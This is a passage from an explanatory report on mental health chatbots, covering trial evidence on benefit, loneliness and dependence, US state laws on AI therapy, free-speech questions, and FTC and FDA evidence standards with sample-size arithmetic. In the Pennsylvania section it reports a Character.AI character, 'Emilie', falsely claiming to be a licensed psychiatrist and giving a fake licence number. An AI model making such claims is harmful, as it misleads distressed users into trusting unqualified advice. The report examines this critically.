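Some participants may also have improved because they expected to, since they knew they were using an AI designed for mental health. Participants rated their own symptoms inside the app, and some may have understated them because they liked the product.

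The study also left out users who didn't complete at least one follow-up questionnaire, so someone who disliked Ash on the first day and deleted it would not appear in the results. The researchers found that missing questionnaires made no significant difference among the people they included, but they couldn't check this for the people they left out. By weeks seven to ten, 54% of participants were still using Ash, and in the second half of the year only 35% used it at all. The participants' improvement lasted anyway, which could mean that Ash taught them something durable or that they would have recovered without it.

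In the two groups that were getting better, more engaged users improved more. People who feel a chatbot is helping have a reason to keep using it, so the heavier use may not have caused the greater improvement. The study excluded people with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts, so its low rate of deterioration (about 2% for depression at six weeks) does not apply to everyone who might download the app.

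Patent medicine makers also offered satisfied customers as evidence, but they chose which letters to print and made many of them up. Hull and colleagues used standard questionnaires, disclosed their financial interests and reported that more than half of their participants did not respond. Their study is therefore much better evidence than a collection of testimonials, and it gives researchers good reason to run a randomised trial of Ash. Like testimonials, however, it does not show whether the product caused the recovery.

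### Loneliness and dependence

A chatbot might relieve distress in the short term while making its user more isolated. The four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT linked heavier use of ChatGPT with loneliness and emotional dependence. The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Voice at first appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. People who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier than those in open-ended conversations but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot.

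Those comparisons are more reliable than the link with heavy use because the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation. Personal conversations appeared to have one harm and one benefit, so a simple warning against confiding in chatbots is hard to support. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether people would have been less lonely without it.

Flourish's trial did have a group without the app. Loneliness fell in both groups during the term, but slightly faster among app users. Cachia and colleagues suspect that this was because the app encourages students to do things with other people, such as thanking a friend or complimenting someone. Students also used it for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week. Brief use that encourages contact with friends may have quite different effects from long daily conversations with a companion chatbot, so the two trials do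 not necessarily conflict. Ash's users also became less lonely, but that finding is weaker because there was no control group.

In the maternal health trial, people who used the chatbot more had higher anxiety scores. As Yesil notes, anxious people may have used it more often, or its answers may have made them more anxious. Researchers could better distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning people different limits on chatbot use and following them long enough to see whether dependence develops.

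Dependence appears to be a serious problem for a minority of users. Torous and Cipriani describe people who formed online support groups for chatbot addiction after doctors did not take them seriously. They also report growing concern about people who become attached to a chatbot and then get worse when the company updates or removes it. A trial lasting a few weeks would miss this decline unless the researchers kept measuring symptoms after taking the chatbot away.

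### Compared with what?

For someone who would otherwise get no help, the most relevant trials are those that compare chatbots with a waitlist or no treatment. They suggest a modest short-term benefit for depression and a smaller one for anxiety. The waitlist trials may overstate the benefit, because people who know that help is coming may put off steps they might otherwise take, such as exercising more or calling a doctor.

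The benefit could still matter because many people are in this position. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Jacobson estimates that there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A small average improvement could bring a lot of relief across so many people if it lasted and the product rarely caused harm, but the trials have not established either. Jacobson also says nothing replaces in-person care and hopes software and therapists can work together.

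The evidence for choosing a chatbot is much weaker for people who could see a therapist. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises the 18-trial meta-analysis as finding an effect on depression similar to that of face-to-face therapy over four to eight weeks, but none of the comparisons it lists is with a face-to-face therapist. Fourteen of the trials compared the chatbot with a waitlist, no treatment, or books and other information, and two compared it with patients' usual care. Comparing a chatbot's advantage over a book with a therapist's advantage in some other trial does not show that the two are equally good.

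Two trials published in 2026 set out to compare AI with people more directly, but neither could show that a chatbot can replace a therapist. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assigned 90 young adults to an AI chatbot, human peer counsellors or no treatment for four weeks. The researchers told the people with human counsellors that they were talking to an AI, so that both groups would have similar expectations. This helped isolate the quality of the conversation, but it also removed any benefit of knowing that another person cares. The counsellors were not experienced therapists, and with 30 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference.

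In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) tested a more limited role for AI. Their 263 participants followed an online treatment course and received feedback from either a person or an AI. The researchers told some participants the truth about who had written the feedback and misled others, which helps separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of believing a human wrote it. However, a psychologist reviewed the AI's feedback, so the trial tested an assistant to a therapist rather than a consumer chatbot, whose replies nobody checks before they are sent.

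A chatbot could also change whether people seek other care. It might persuade a reluctant user to see a doctor, or give just enough relief to make an appointment seem unnecessary. Kuta and colleagues excluded people who were already in psychiatric treatment and measured symptoms for only three weeks, so their trial could not detect much of either effect. The maternal health trial counted some forms of care over a year and found no significant difference in emergency visits or check-ups after birth. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that chatbots keep people away from doctors, but those visits were not for mental health treatment, the care a therapy chatbot would be most likely to displace.

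## May a chatbot be called a therapist?

A growing number of US states bar companies from presenting a chatbot as a licensed professional, and a few also forbid chatbots to do a therapist's work under any name. Most of these laws date from 2025 or 2026. They deal well with a chatbot that invents a licence number, but less well with one that offers therapy exercises without calling itself a therapist.

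### Titles and activities

Title protection limits who may use a professional title, while a practice restriction limits who may do the work. California reserves the title "psychologist" for licence holders, so an unlicensed person who advertises as a psychologist breaks the law even if the advice is good. The same person could give much of the same advice as a "life coach". Pennsylvania restricts the practice of medicine, so someone who treats patients without a medical licence breaks the law even without claiming to be a doctor.

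Title protection is easy to enforce, because a board only has to compare an advertisement with its list of licence holders. A company can also easily avoid it by choosing another word. Restricting the practice of therapy prevents this, but legislators then have to define the practice, and friends also do much of what therapists do, such as listening and reassuring.

Neither kind of law requires anyone to test whether a treatment works, and no board requires a counsellor to outperform a sham control. A licence shows that a person has passed exams and completed supervised practice, and a board can revoke it if the person behaves badly.

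"Therapist" is hard to reserve for mental health professionals because massage, speech and physical therapists use the word too. US licensing laws therefore tend to protect longer titles, such as "licensed marriage and family therapist", and often let anyone use "therapist" alone.

Britain leaves more titles unrestricted. The law reserves titles such as "clinical psychologist" and "art therapist" for people on a statutory register, but anyone may use "therapist", "psychotherapist" or "counsellor". In 2007 the government planned to regulate psychotherapists and counsellors by law. Many of them objected, and a new government dropped the plan in 2011 in favour of voluntary registers. A British company could therefore sell an "AI therapist" without breaking any law on titles, though it could still face action for misleading its customers. Germany reserves "Psychotherapeut" for licensed practitioners.

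A voluntary professional body can suspend its own members, but it could not suspend a chatbot company that never joined. Cotton (2025), a business scholar and former National Health Service psychotherapist, describes how Britain's largest professional body suspended an online therapy platform in 2024, after a BBC radio programme examined the risks of such services. Cotton expects consumer law to do more, since a 2024 Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover for unfair commercial practices.

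### Laws about claims

Tennessee has the simplest of the new American laws. Since July 2026, nobody there may claim, in advertising or elsewhere, that AI is a qualified mental health professional or can do the work of one. Moen (*state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, 2026) notes that the law is one sentence long and requires nothing else. A company can comply by editing its website and checking what its chatbot tells people about itself.

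California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies the state's existing rules on professional titles to AI. It covers both advertising and how a system functions. A company may not use words that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice, and the boards that license health professionals can enforce the rule.

Seven months after AB 489 took effect, CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) reported that anyone could still talk to a chatbot character named "Psychologist", which described itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening". A company could argue that nobody would mistake a character on an AI site for a licensed human. That defence would work better against AB 489 than against a rule like Delaware's, which bans certain titles whether or not anyone is misled. According to the law firm Cooley, the Delaware law prohibits a "nonhuman entity"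 from using "doctor", "registered nurse" or similar titles. The law also bars such an entity from holding a licence or practising medicine.

Part of Nevada's AB 406, in force since July 2025, also restricts claims by barring companies that provide an AI system from stating or implying that it is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor.

These laws resemble the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act as Justice Holmes interpreted it, because they punish false statements about what a product is but don't require the product to be effective. An ineffective chatbot would comply with all of them if it described itself accurately.

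### Laws about the activity

Since August 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has forbidden any person or company to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health.

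The word "improve" makes the definition very broad. A breathing exercise can improve someone's mental health without treating any disorder, so a product that the FDA leaves alone as general wellness could be illegal therapy in Illinois. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people who have had similar problems, and public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", but it has no general exemption for wellness products. A meditation recording would probably qualify as self-help. It is less clear whether a chatbot that answers each user individually counts as "materials".

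The Act also limits how therapists use AI. A therapist may use it for scheduling, billing and keeping notes. Using it in a recorded or transcribed session requires written consent, and accepting an app's general terms of use does not count. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, but AI may not make therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients.

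On a plain reading, that last rule would keep Limbic's Unpacked, the voice agent in the FDA's TEMPO pilot, out of Illinois, even though clinicians oversee its sessions. The Act has no exception for FDA-authorised products. A company whose chatbot had outperformed a sham treatment in a large trial would face the same ban as one that had never run a trial.

Rhode Island copied the Illinois law almost word for word in June 2026, according to Moen, and Vermont passed its own version the same month. The second part of Nevada's law is narrower and bans companies from offering a system that is "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Nevada also bars schools from using AI as a counsellor, psychologist or social worker, and clinicians from using it in direct care.

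### Utah's conditions

Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, allows mental health chatbots under certain conditions. The chatbot must tell users that it is an AI before they start, again if they return after seven days away, and whenever they ask. The company may not sell users' health information or what they type, or use their messages to target advertising. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains a defence if the state later accuses it of breaking the law.

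Utah also has a formal agreement with ElizaChat, a mental health app, that gives the company some relief from state rules if it follows agreed terms. *States Confront Oversight Of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down* (Becker, 2026) reports that Utah let another company's AI renew routine prescriptions on its own, and that the state's medical licensing board reportedly recommended suspending the programme immediately because of the risk to patients.

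The weakness of HB 452 is that a company does not have to show that its chatbot helps anyone. The disclosure rules address deception and the data rules address privacy, but a chatbot could comply with both and still give poor advice.

### Why the counts differ, and what the laws cost

Published counts of state "bans" vary because the laws differ. Moen counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots, including Utah, which permits them. Four of the six (Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont) forbid offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) leaves out Utah and adds Colorado and Maine, which may be missing from Moen's list because it includes only laws that could be read on an official source. Ruder also counts Tennessee, where a chatbot may offer anything as long as nobody presents it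 as a professional. These counts exclude the separate laws on companion chatbots.

| State | What the law forbids | Penalty per violation | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Claiming that AI is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 | The state, and consumers through private lawsuits |
| Nevada | Claiming that AI is a therapist, or offering a system programmed to provide care | Up to $15,000 | Division of Public and Behavioral Health |
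| Illinois | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Up to $10,000 | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
| Utah | Failing to disclose that it is AI, selling users' data, or targeting advertising from their messages | Up to $2,500 | Division of Consumer Protection |

The Illinois Act does not define what counts as one violation. If a chatbot had 1,000 users in the state, the maximum penalty could be $10,000 if offering the illegal service is one violation, or $10 million if serving each user is a separate one. The department must hold a hearing first and consider how much harm the company caused, so the higher figure is unlikely for a product that hurt nobody, but the risk might still deter a small company.

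Some companies reacted before any penalty. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash was showing people in Illinois a message urging them to email their legislators about the ban. Earkick changed its description from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care". Patent medicine makers responded to the 1906 Act in much the same ways. Some withdrew a product, and others rewrote the label.

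### The bill California rejected

California came close to adopting a version of the Illinois law. SB 903 passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

The bill had narrowed as it moved through the legislature. An early California Legislature analysis describes a ban on offering psychotherapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), omitted the word "improve" and covered only services to diagnose or treat a disorder. Its definition of therapeutic communication excluded general wellness education. The bill would have barred companies from advertising psychotherapy through a companion chatbot or claiming that such a chatbot was a therapist. In professional care, it would have allowed AI to engage in therapeutic communication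 with patients only if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the communication, or if the FDA had authorised the AI for that use and the AI complied with federal health privacy law.

The FDA exception was the bill's main improvement on the Illinois Act. It would have let a company use a chatbot to treat Californians after gaining authorisation with evidence, while still barring companies from claiming that an untested chatbot could treat them.

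Newsom objected mainly to the breadth of the restrictions. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he particularly disliked requiring a professional to directly approve routine screening decisions. Under the bill, an AI could have given a patient a standard depression questionnaire, added up the score and sent it to a clinician, but it could not have used the score to decide how urgently the patient needed help. A clinic with a long waiting list might want software to make that decision, although a mistake could leave a suicidal patient waiting. Newsom invited legislators to keep working on ways to preserve professional judgement.

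On the same day, Newsom's office announced that he had signed AB 1979. The law requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgement when software helps guide care, and it bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licence holders. It also puts health care chatbots under California's medical confidentiality law. Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding an AI's advice, because the bill would have had labour officials decide questions about clinical standards.

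A practical problem remains for any law that relies on a professional to supervise the software. A therapist who has 15 minutes to approve 30 AI-drafted treatment plans is legally responsible for all of them but can hardly review them. Nonalgorithmic points out that giving clinicians the final say does not settle what happens when they resist a system their employer has bought and wants everyone to use.

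### Pennsylvania and "Emilie"

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under the state's medical practice act, a law written for people. The governor's office called the suit the first of its kind announced by a governor.

According to Cooley, a state investigator opened an account on Character.AI, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called "Emilie", described as "Doctor of psychiatry". Emilie claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and practised psychiatry for seven years, and offered to carry out a psychiatric assessment. It also claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

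The medical practice act forbids an unlicensed person to practise medicine, to purport to practise it, or to use a title or any other means to suggest that they are authorised to practise. So the state may be able to win without showing that Emilie treated or harmed anyone. The families suing over suicides have a much harder task, because they must link a chatbot's words to a death.

Character.AI responds that its characters are fictional and created by users, and that people use them for entertainment and role-play. It displays notices in the chat that the characters are not real people, and that users should treat everything a character says as fiction and not rely on characters for professional advice.

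The defence has some merit. An actor who plays a psychiatrist does not practise medicine, and the investigator knew that Emilie was a program. But an actor on television can't offer to assess a particular viewer. A user in distress might also trust a specific licence number in the conversation more than a general notice beside it. Cooley warns that disclaimers can hurt a company, because they may show that it knew the law.

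The state's case may be weakest on who made the claim. The medical practice act applies to someone who presents themselves as authorised to practise. A user apparently wrote Emilie's description, a language model produced the licence number, and Character Technologies ran the service without calling itself a doctor. To rule for the state, the court would have to attribute the model's words to the company. That seems reasonable, since nobody else could have prevented them, but the act was not written for such a case.

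When Cooley discussed the case in June 2026, no court had decided whether the act applies to Character.AI, and it was too early to say whether other states would follow. Even if Pennsylvania wins, the effect could be limited, because the company could block its characters from claiming licences but let them keep discussing patients' symptoms.

### A chatbot that never uses the word

Suppose a woman tells a general-purpose chatbot that she made a mistake at work and expects to lose her job. The chatbot asks what evidence she has, helps her write down other explanations, and suggests she repeat the exercise tomorrow. A cognitive behavioural therapist might do the same. The chatbot never calls itself a therapist, and its maker advertises it for writing and research.

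The Tennessee law would not apply, because nobody has claimed that the chatbot can act as a professional. AB 489 and Delaware's rule on titles would not apply either. If the woman asked whether the chatbot could be her therapist and it agreed, the Tennessee and Nevada laws might apply, so a company would need to control its model's statements about itself as well as its advertisements.

Nevada's restriction on the activity probably would not apply, because the company did not program the chatbot specifically to provide mental health care. The same exercise would be much more likely to break the law in an app built around cognitive behavioural therapy.

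Illinois is the hardest case. The exercise might well improve the woman's mental health, and no licensed professional conducted it, so the state could argue that the company was providing therapy. The company could reply that it provides a general question-answering tool, and that the exercise is self-help that does not purport to be therapy. The Act covers services "provided to" improve mental health, which suggests that purpose matters. The dispute would therefore resemble the one over intended use in federal device law. Rhode Island's version would raise the same question, and Vermont's probably would too.

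Utah's law covers a chatbot if its supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe it can. Many people now believe this of ChatGPT, so the law might apply to it. If so, OpenAI would only have to disclose that ChatGPT is an AI and follow the law's rules on data and advertising.

Pennsylvania's medical practice act defines medicine broadly, as an art and science that aims at curing disease and preserving health, "with or without drugs". Read literally, that could cover the woman's exercise, but it could also cover a fitness instructor's work. The board chose to sue over a character that claimed to have a licence, which is much easier to condemn.

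These laws therefore restrict products built for mental health the most, while people can have a similar conversation with a general-purpose chatbot. The FDA's wellness policy does almost the opposite, because it most clearly protects purpose-built products that are advertised carefully. If a state ban leads Ash to withdraw, some of its users will probably turn to ChatGPT. In the ChatMind trial, people using ChatGPT improved about as much as those using the therapy app, so Ash's users might lose little by switching, but they would be no safer.

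Licensing left a similar gap in the nineteenth century. In 1889 the Supreme Court upheld a West Virginia law that required doctors to have a licence, and most states had such laws by about 1900. Yet by Troesken's figures, Americans' spending on patent medicines roughly doubled between 1889 and 1919. The licensing laws controlled who could treat patients, so they did not apply to a grocer who sold a patent medicine such as Peruna. Britain's Pharmacy Act of 1868 restricted the sale of poisons to qualified chemists but explicitly exempted patent medicines. A chatbot is harder to classify than a bottle of medicine because it is sold like a product but talks to its user like a practitioner.

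### Talk as treatment and free speech

Therapy is largely talk, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*, which affects how far a state can regulate talk as treatment, though the case is not about AI.

Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged a state law that forbade licensed therapists to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts had treated her counselling as professional conduct, which a state can regulate fairly freely even when it involves words. The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion held that the law, as applied to talk therapy, regulated speech according to the viewpoint expressed, because it let counsellors support a young client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted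 to avoid one. The court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a much stricter test.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that states have long regulated medical treatment and should not lose that power just because a treatment uses words. Her concern is serious because bad advice from a therapist can injure a patient as surely as a bad prescription can.

The ruling weakens the argument that therapy is conduct and so falls largely outside the First Amendment, but it does not settle whether Illinois's AI law is valid. Colorado had restricted one side of a dispute, while Illinois forbids unlicensed therapy regardless of viewpoint. Justice Elena Kagan, who agreed with the result in *Chiles*, wrote separately that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question. Chiles also had a licence and did not challenge Colorado's power to require one.

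Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. If other courts follow the judge in Garcia's case and let companies assert their users' right to receive speech, a company might be able to challenge the Illinois Act by arguing that adults have a right to hear a chatbot's advice.

The laws on claims are much safer from a First Amendment challenge. The Supreme Court has long allowed governments to ban false or misleading advertising, and a made-up licence number is a false statement of fact. States can also usually require sellers to disclose plain facts, such as that a chatbot is an AI, although Utah's other rules might need a separate defence. The laws that most control what chatbots do are therefore the most open to challenge.

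### Who might lose from a ban

The other common objection is that bans take help away from people who have no alternative. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 903, says that nearly one-third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. Padilla uses this shortage to explain why people turn to chatbots and need protection, but it is also a reason to worry about what those people would do without chatbots.

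Supporters of the bans can reply that people lose little when an unproven product is withdrawn. The modest results of the trials partly support them, but a ban does not increase the number of therapists. Of the people in Illinois who stopped using Ash, some may have found a therapist, some probably opened ChatGPT, and others may have gone without help. Researchers could learn more by comparing use of mental health services in Illinois and neighbouring states before and after August 2025.

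Critics also suspect, with some evidence, that therapists support these laws to protect their income. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from the department that enforces the Act, presents protecting behavioural health workers' jobs as one of the Act's benefits. SB 903's sponsors included associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, as well as a health workers' union.

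The professions were divided, however. A California State Assembly analysis lists the California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association among SB 903's opponents, alongside the technology trade group TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce. Hospitals and doctors may have had their own financial interest in using AI more freely. Supporters with a financial interest can also be right. The producers who backed the 1906 Act partly to hurt their competitors were right that food and drug labels were dishonest.

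A better test is whether a law's details fit its stated aim. Illinois has good reasons to exempt clergy and peer supporters. It does not want to police ordinary kindness or religion, and a person can notice when someone is in danger and call for help. The case for banning an AI product that has passed a rigorous trial and FDA review is much weaker. If the aim is to protect patients from untested treatment, the Act should let a company avoid the ban by testing its product. As written, the Act protects therapists from competition with chatbots, including effective ones.

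## What evidence should a claim to help require?

A company that says its chatbot helps people unwind should need less proof than one that says its chatbot treats depression in people who see no clinician. American regulators already partly follow this principle. The FTC expects every advertiser to have evidence that suits its claim. The FDA asks for more evidence, but only from makers of medical devices. Both agencies developed their standards for products that stay the same after testing, but a chatbot may change.

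### What advertisers must already have

Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must hold before making a claim. For health claims, the FTC expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence". In December 2022 its staff published new guidance on what that phrase means, replacing a 1998 guide to advertising dietary supplements. The new guidance also covers health apps, according to Hunton's *FTC revises longstanding dietary supplement guide to cover all health products*, so it applies to wellness chatbots that the FDA does not regulate.

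FTC staff generally expect randomised, controlled trials in people. They set no minimum number of trials and care more about quality than quantity. Inside Privacy's *FTC issues new guidance regarding health products* adds that the results should be statistically significant and clinically meaningful (large enough to matter to a patient). The evidence required also depends on the type of claim and product, how feasible the research is, what experts consider reasonable, and the consequences if the claim is false. A false promise to treat depression could keep a sick person from getting care, so the FTC has grounds to require stronger evidence for that claim than for a promise to help people unwind.

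Qualifiers such as "helps", "may" and "promising" are probably not enough to satisfy the FTC when the evidence for a claim is weak, according to McDermott's *FTC Issues New Health Products Compliance Guidance*. Under the FDA's wellness policy, by contrast, a phrase such as "may help living well with anxiety" can keep a product out of review. A company could therefore follow the FDA's policy and still break the FTC's rule if no good study supported the claim.

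Lawyers who represent advertisers think the FTC has gone too far. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* argues that since about 2010 the agency has tried to impose a drug-level standard on products that are not drugs. An article on JD Supra contends that parts of the guidance conflict with the law and that the 1998 version, which relied on what experts in the relevant field would consider adequate, was better. The guidance does not bind the courts, so the FTC might have to defend it in court. But the objection is weak for claims to treat depression, because experts in that field already expect randomised trials.

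The closest precedent is the FTC's 2016 settlement with Lumos Labs, which sold the brain-training app Lumosity. The FTC alleged that the company had no sound basis for claiming that its games improved performance at work and school and could delay cognitive decline. Some of the claims concerned psychiatric conditions, including post-traumatic stress disorder and ADHD (GamesIndustry.biz, *Lumos Labs to pay $2m Deceptive Advertising settlement*). The company also collected testimonials through contests with prizes such as iPads and trips to San Francisco, which the FTC alleged it did not disclose to customers (*Lumosity To Pay $2 Million To Settle FTC Claims*).

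Lumos Labs paid $2 million and had to offer subscribers an easy way to cancel. The order included a $50 million judgment, but the FTC did not collect the rest because of the company's finances, according to Techlicious' *Lumosity pay 2 million fine for deceptive ads on brain training games*. The order also required the company and its two co-founders to have competent and reliable scientific evidence for future claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Lumos Labs Settles With FTC Over Brain Training Program Claims*.

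A chatbot company that promised to relieve anxiety without evidence from a good trial would be in much the same position as Lumos Labs. But Lumos Labs settled, so no court decided how much evidence its claims needed. The FTC also acted only after customers had paid, and it had specific advertisements to challenge. It would have much less basis for a case if people used a general-purpose chatbot for support and its maker had never advertised that use.

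### What the FDA's advisers asked for

Companies adjust their claims to the proof regulators demand. Mattioli compared company websites from before and after April 2020, when the FDA temporarily stopped asking for clinical data on psychiatric apps. Youper changed its description from "Emotional Health Assistant" to "AI Therapy". Woebot's site first offered to help users "feel the best" and later advertised "clinically-validated therapy programs". The timing suggests the companies were responding to the new policy, though Mattioli acknowledges there is no direct evidence of this.

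Pamela Scott of the FDA told the November 2025 advisory meeting that when the agency does enforce its special controls, the clinical data usually come from double-blind trials with a placebo. She then asked the committee what would make a good sham treatment for comparison with a chatbot.

The FDA asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot, built on a large language model, for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The patient in the example had repeatedly refused therapy and would use the chatbot alone at home.

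Ray Dorsey, a neurologist on the committee, proposed giving all participants a basic app with advice such as exercising more, and giving half of them the chatbot as well. Participants might not know which version was the treatment, though many would probably guess if they had heard the study was about a chatbot. The psychiatrist Wayne Goodman suggested a control chatbot that offered only support and relaxation exercises. Participants would find it harder to recognize as the control, but it might also help them. John Torous wanted several comparisons, including a mindfulness app and no treatment at all.

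FDA's *Brief Summary on the topic Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) records that the committee also wanted trials to measure both symptoms and functional outcomes, meaning what a person can do, such as work, study or see friends. Someone's score on a depression questionnaire can fall by several points while they still cannot leave the house. Dorsey suggested counting daily steps, which is objective and cheap with a phone, although a person can walk more without being less depressed.

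To assess safety, the advisers asked for the false-negative rate, the share of real crises that the chatbot fails to recognise. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist, wanted the rate to include self-injury without suicidal intent. A company should also report false alarms, because a chatbot that treated every sad message as an emergency would miss no crises but be of little use. Omer Liran, a psychiatrist, wanted researchers to look for delusions, isolation and lost friendships, which he said many of the studies he had seen did not record.

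Jackson also objected to trials that exclude the people most likely to use the product, such as those with several disorders. Including them makes a trial more realistic but riskier, so the committee recommended testing a chatbot first with a clinician overseeing its use, then without one.

As the list of outcomes grew, Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist, worried that "nobody's ever going to make it through the approval process", according to the FDA's transcript. He suggested leaving some of the more elaborate measures until after approval, when a company might have to collect them for a tenth of its patients each year. That would be reasonable for slow changes such as making friends, but before selling a chatbot, a company should establish whether it relieves depression at all.

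The FDA then asked about selling the product without a prescription. Goodman said the idea would make him "very nervous" and that he would limit sales to people with mild symptoms, perhaps those scoring below 10 on the PHQ-9. He was not sure that a self-reported score could guarantee that users' symptoms were mild. According to the FDA's 24-hour summary, the committee wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators and a way to confirm that the user had a diagnosis.

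If the chatbot also made the diagnosis, its maker would have to show that its diagnoses closely matched clinicians' and that it could rule out other causes of the symptoms. For example, an underactive thyroid can cause symptoms of depression, and a conversation cannot replace the blood test used to detect it. The advisers considered a product that diagnosed and treated several conditions the riskiest.

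The committee was most uneasy about users aged 21 and under. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say" (Craven, *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, 2025). The committee wanted specialists in young people's mental health to run large trials, with versions of the product designed for each age group. Abrams, of Public Citizen, would not consider autonomous therapy chatbots for children until companies had proved them safe and effective in adults, and perhaps not even then. Testing in adults first is sensible, but in the meantime teenagers will keep using general-purpose chatbots that nobody has tested as mental health treatments.

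### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers give one group a chatbot, give a second a sham, and put a third on a waitlist. After eight weeks, average depression scores have fallen by 6 points with the chatbot, 4 with the sham and 1 on the waitlist. The company could truthfully report a benefit of 5 points over the waitlist or 2 points over the sham.

The 5-point figure is more relevant to someone choosing between this chatbot and nothing. An insurer that could buy a simpler app should look at the 2-point figure, and so should anyone judging a claim that the chatbot's therapy techniques work.

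The choice of control also affects the cost of the trial, because small differences are harder to detect. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 15.7 × SD² ÷ difference²

SD is the standard deviation of people's results. The 15.7 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually use a two-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of finding a difference in either direction when none exists. They also usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 15.7.

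With a standard deviation of 6 points, SD² is 36:

| Control | Expected difference | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | 5 points | 15.7 × 36 ÷ 25 | 23 |
| Sham | 2 points | 15.7 × 36 ÷ 4 | 142 |

A company would therefore need 46 people for a two-group trial against a waitlist and 284 for one against the sham. If one in five dropped out, it would need to recruit 356 for the sham trial. A company with little money therefore has a strong reason to choose the waitlist. If it tested the chatbot against the sham with only 23 people per group, it would detect the 2-point benefit about one time in five, and might wrongly conclude that the chatbot was no better than the sham.

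Very large trials, by contrast, can detect benefits that few patients would notice. With about 2,260 people in each group, researchers would have the same 80% chance of detecting a difference of only half a point. The FTC's expectation that results be clinically meaningful therefore matters, and a company should state before the trial how large a benefit would be worth having.

### One trial or two?

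Public Citizen wants the FDA to require at least two well-designed randomised trials of any AI psychotherapy chatbot. The trials might compare the chatbot with licensed therapists or drug treatment, according to *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026), an article in the group's newsletter, *Worst Pills, Best Pills*.

One reason for a second trial is to reduce the risk of a false positive. If a chatbot is no better than its control, a trial with the usual threshold for statistical significance still has about a 1 in 40 chance of wrongly showing a benefit. For two independent trials, the chance that both do so is about 1 in 1,600. A second trial by a different team could also reveal that the first result depended on unusually attentive staff. But repeating a trial does not correct a flaw in its design. In the invented example, two waitlist trials would both count the 3 points that the sham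 also achieved as an effect of the chatbot's techniques.

A chatbot that is cheap and available at night could be useful even if it were slightly less effective than a therapist. Researchers comparing the two would decide in advance how much worse the chatbot could acceptably be, then test whether the gap was smaller than that. If the limit were 1 point and the two treatments were equally good, the formula gives 566 people per group, whereas the 2026 trial that compared a chatbot with human counsellors had 30.

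Two trials seem a fair requirement for a chatbot that would be a depressed person's only treatment. If a clinician prescribes the chatbot alongside other care, one good trial against a sham may be enough, because the patient loses less if the result is wrong.

### Harms too rare for a trial

A trial large enough to measure benefit can easily miss a rare harm. If a harm affects a proportion p of users, the chance that none of n users experiences it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for p, which gives about 3/n. This upper 95% bound is the highest rate still reasonably consistent with seeing no cases.

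| Users with no cases of the harm | Rate the result cannot rule out | Possible cases among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Up to 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | Up to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Up to 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

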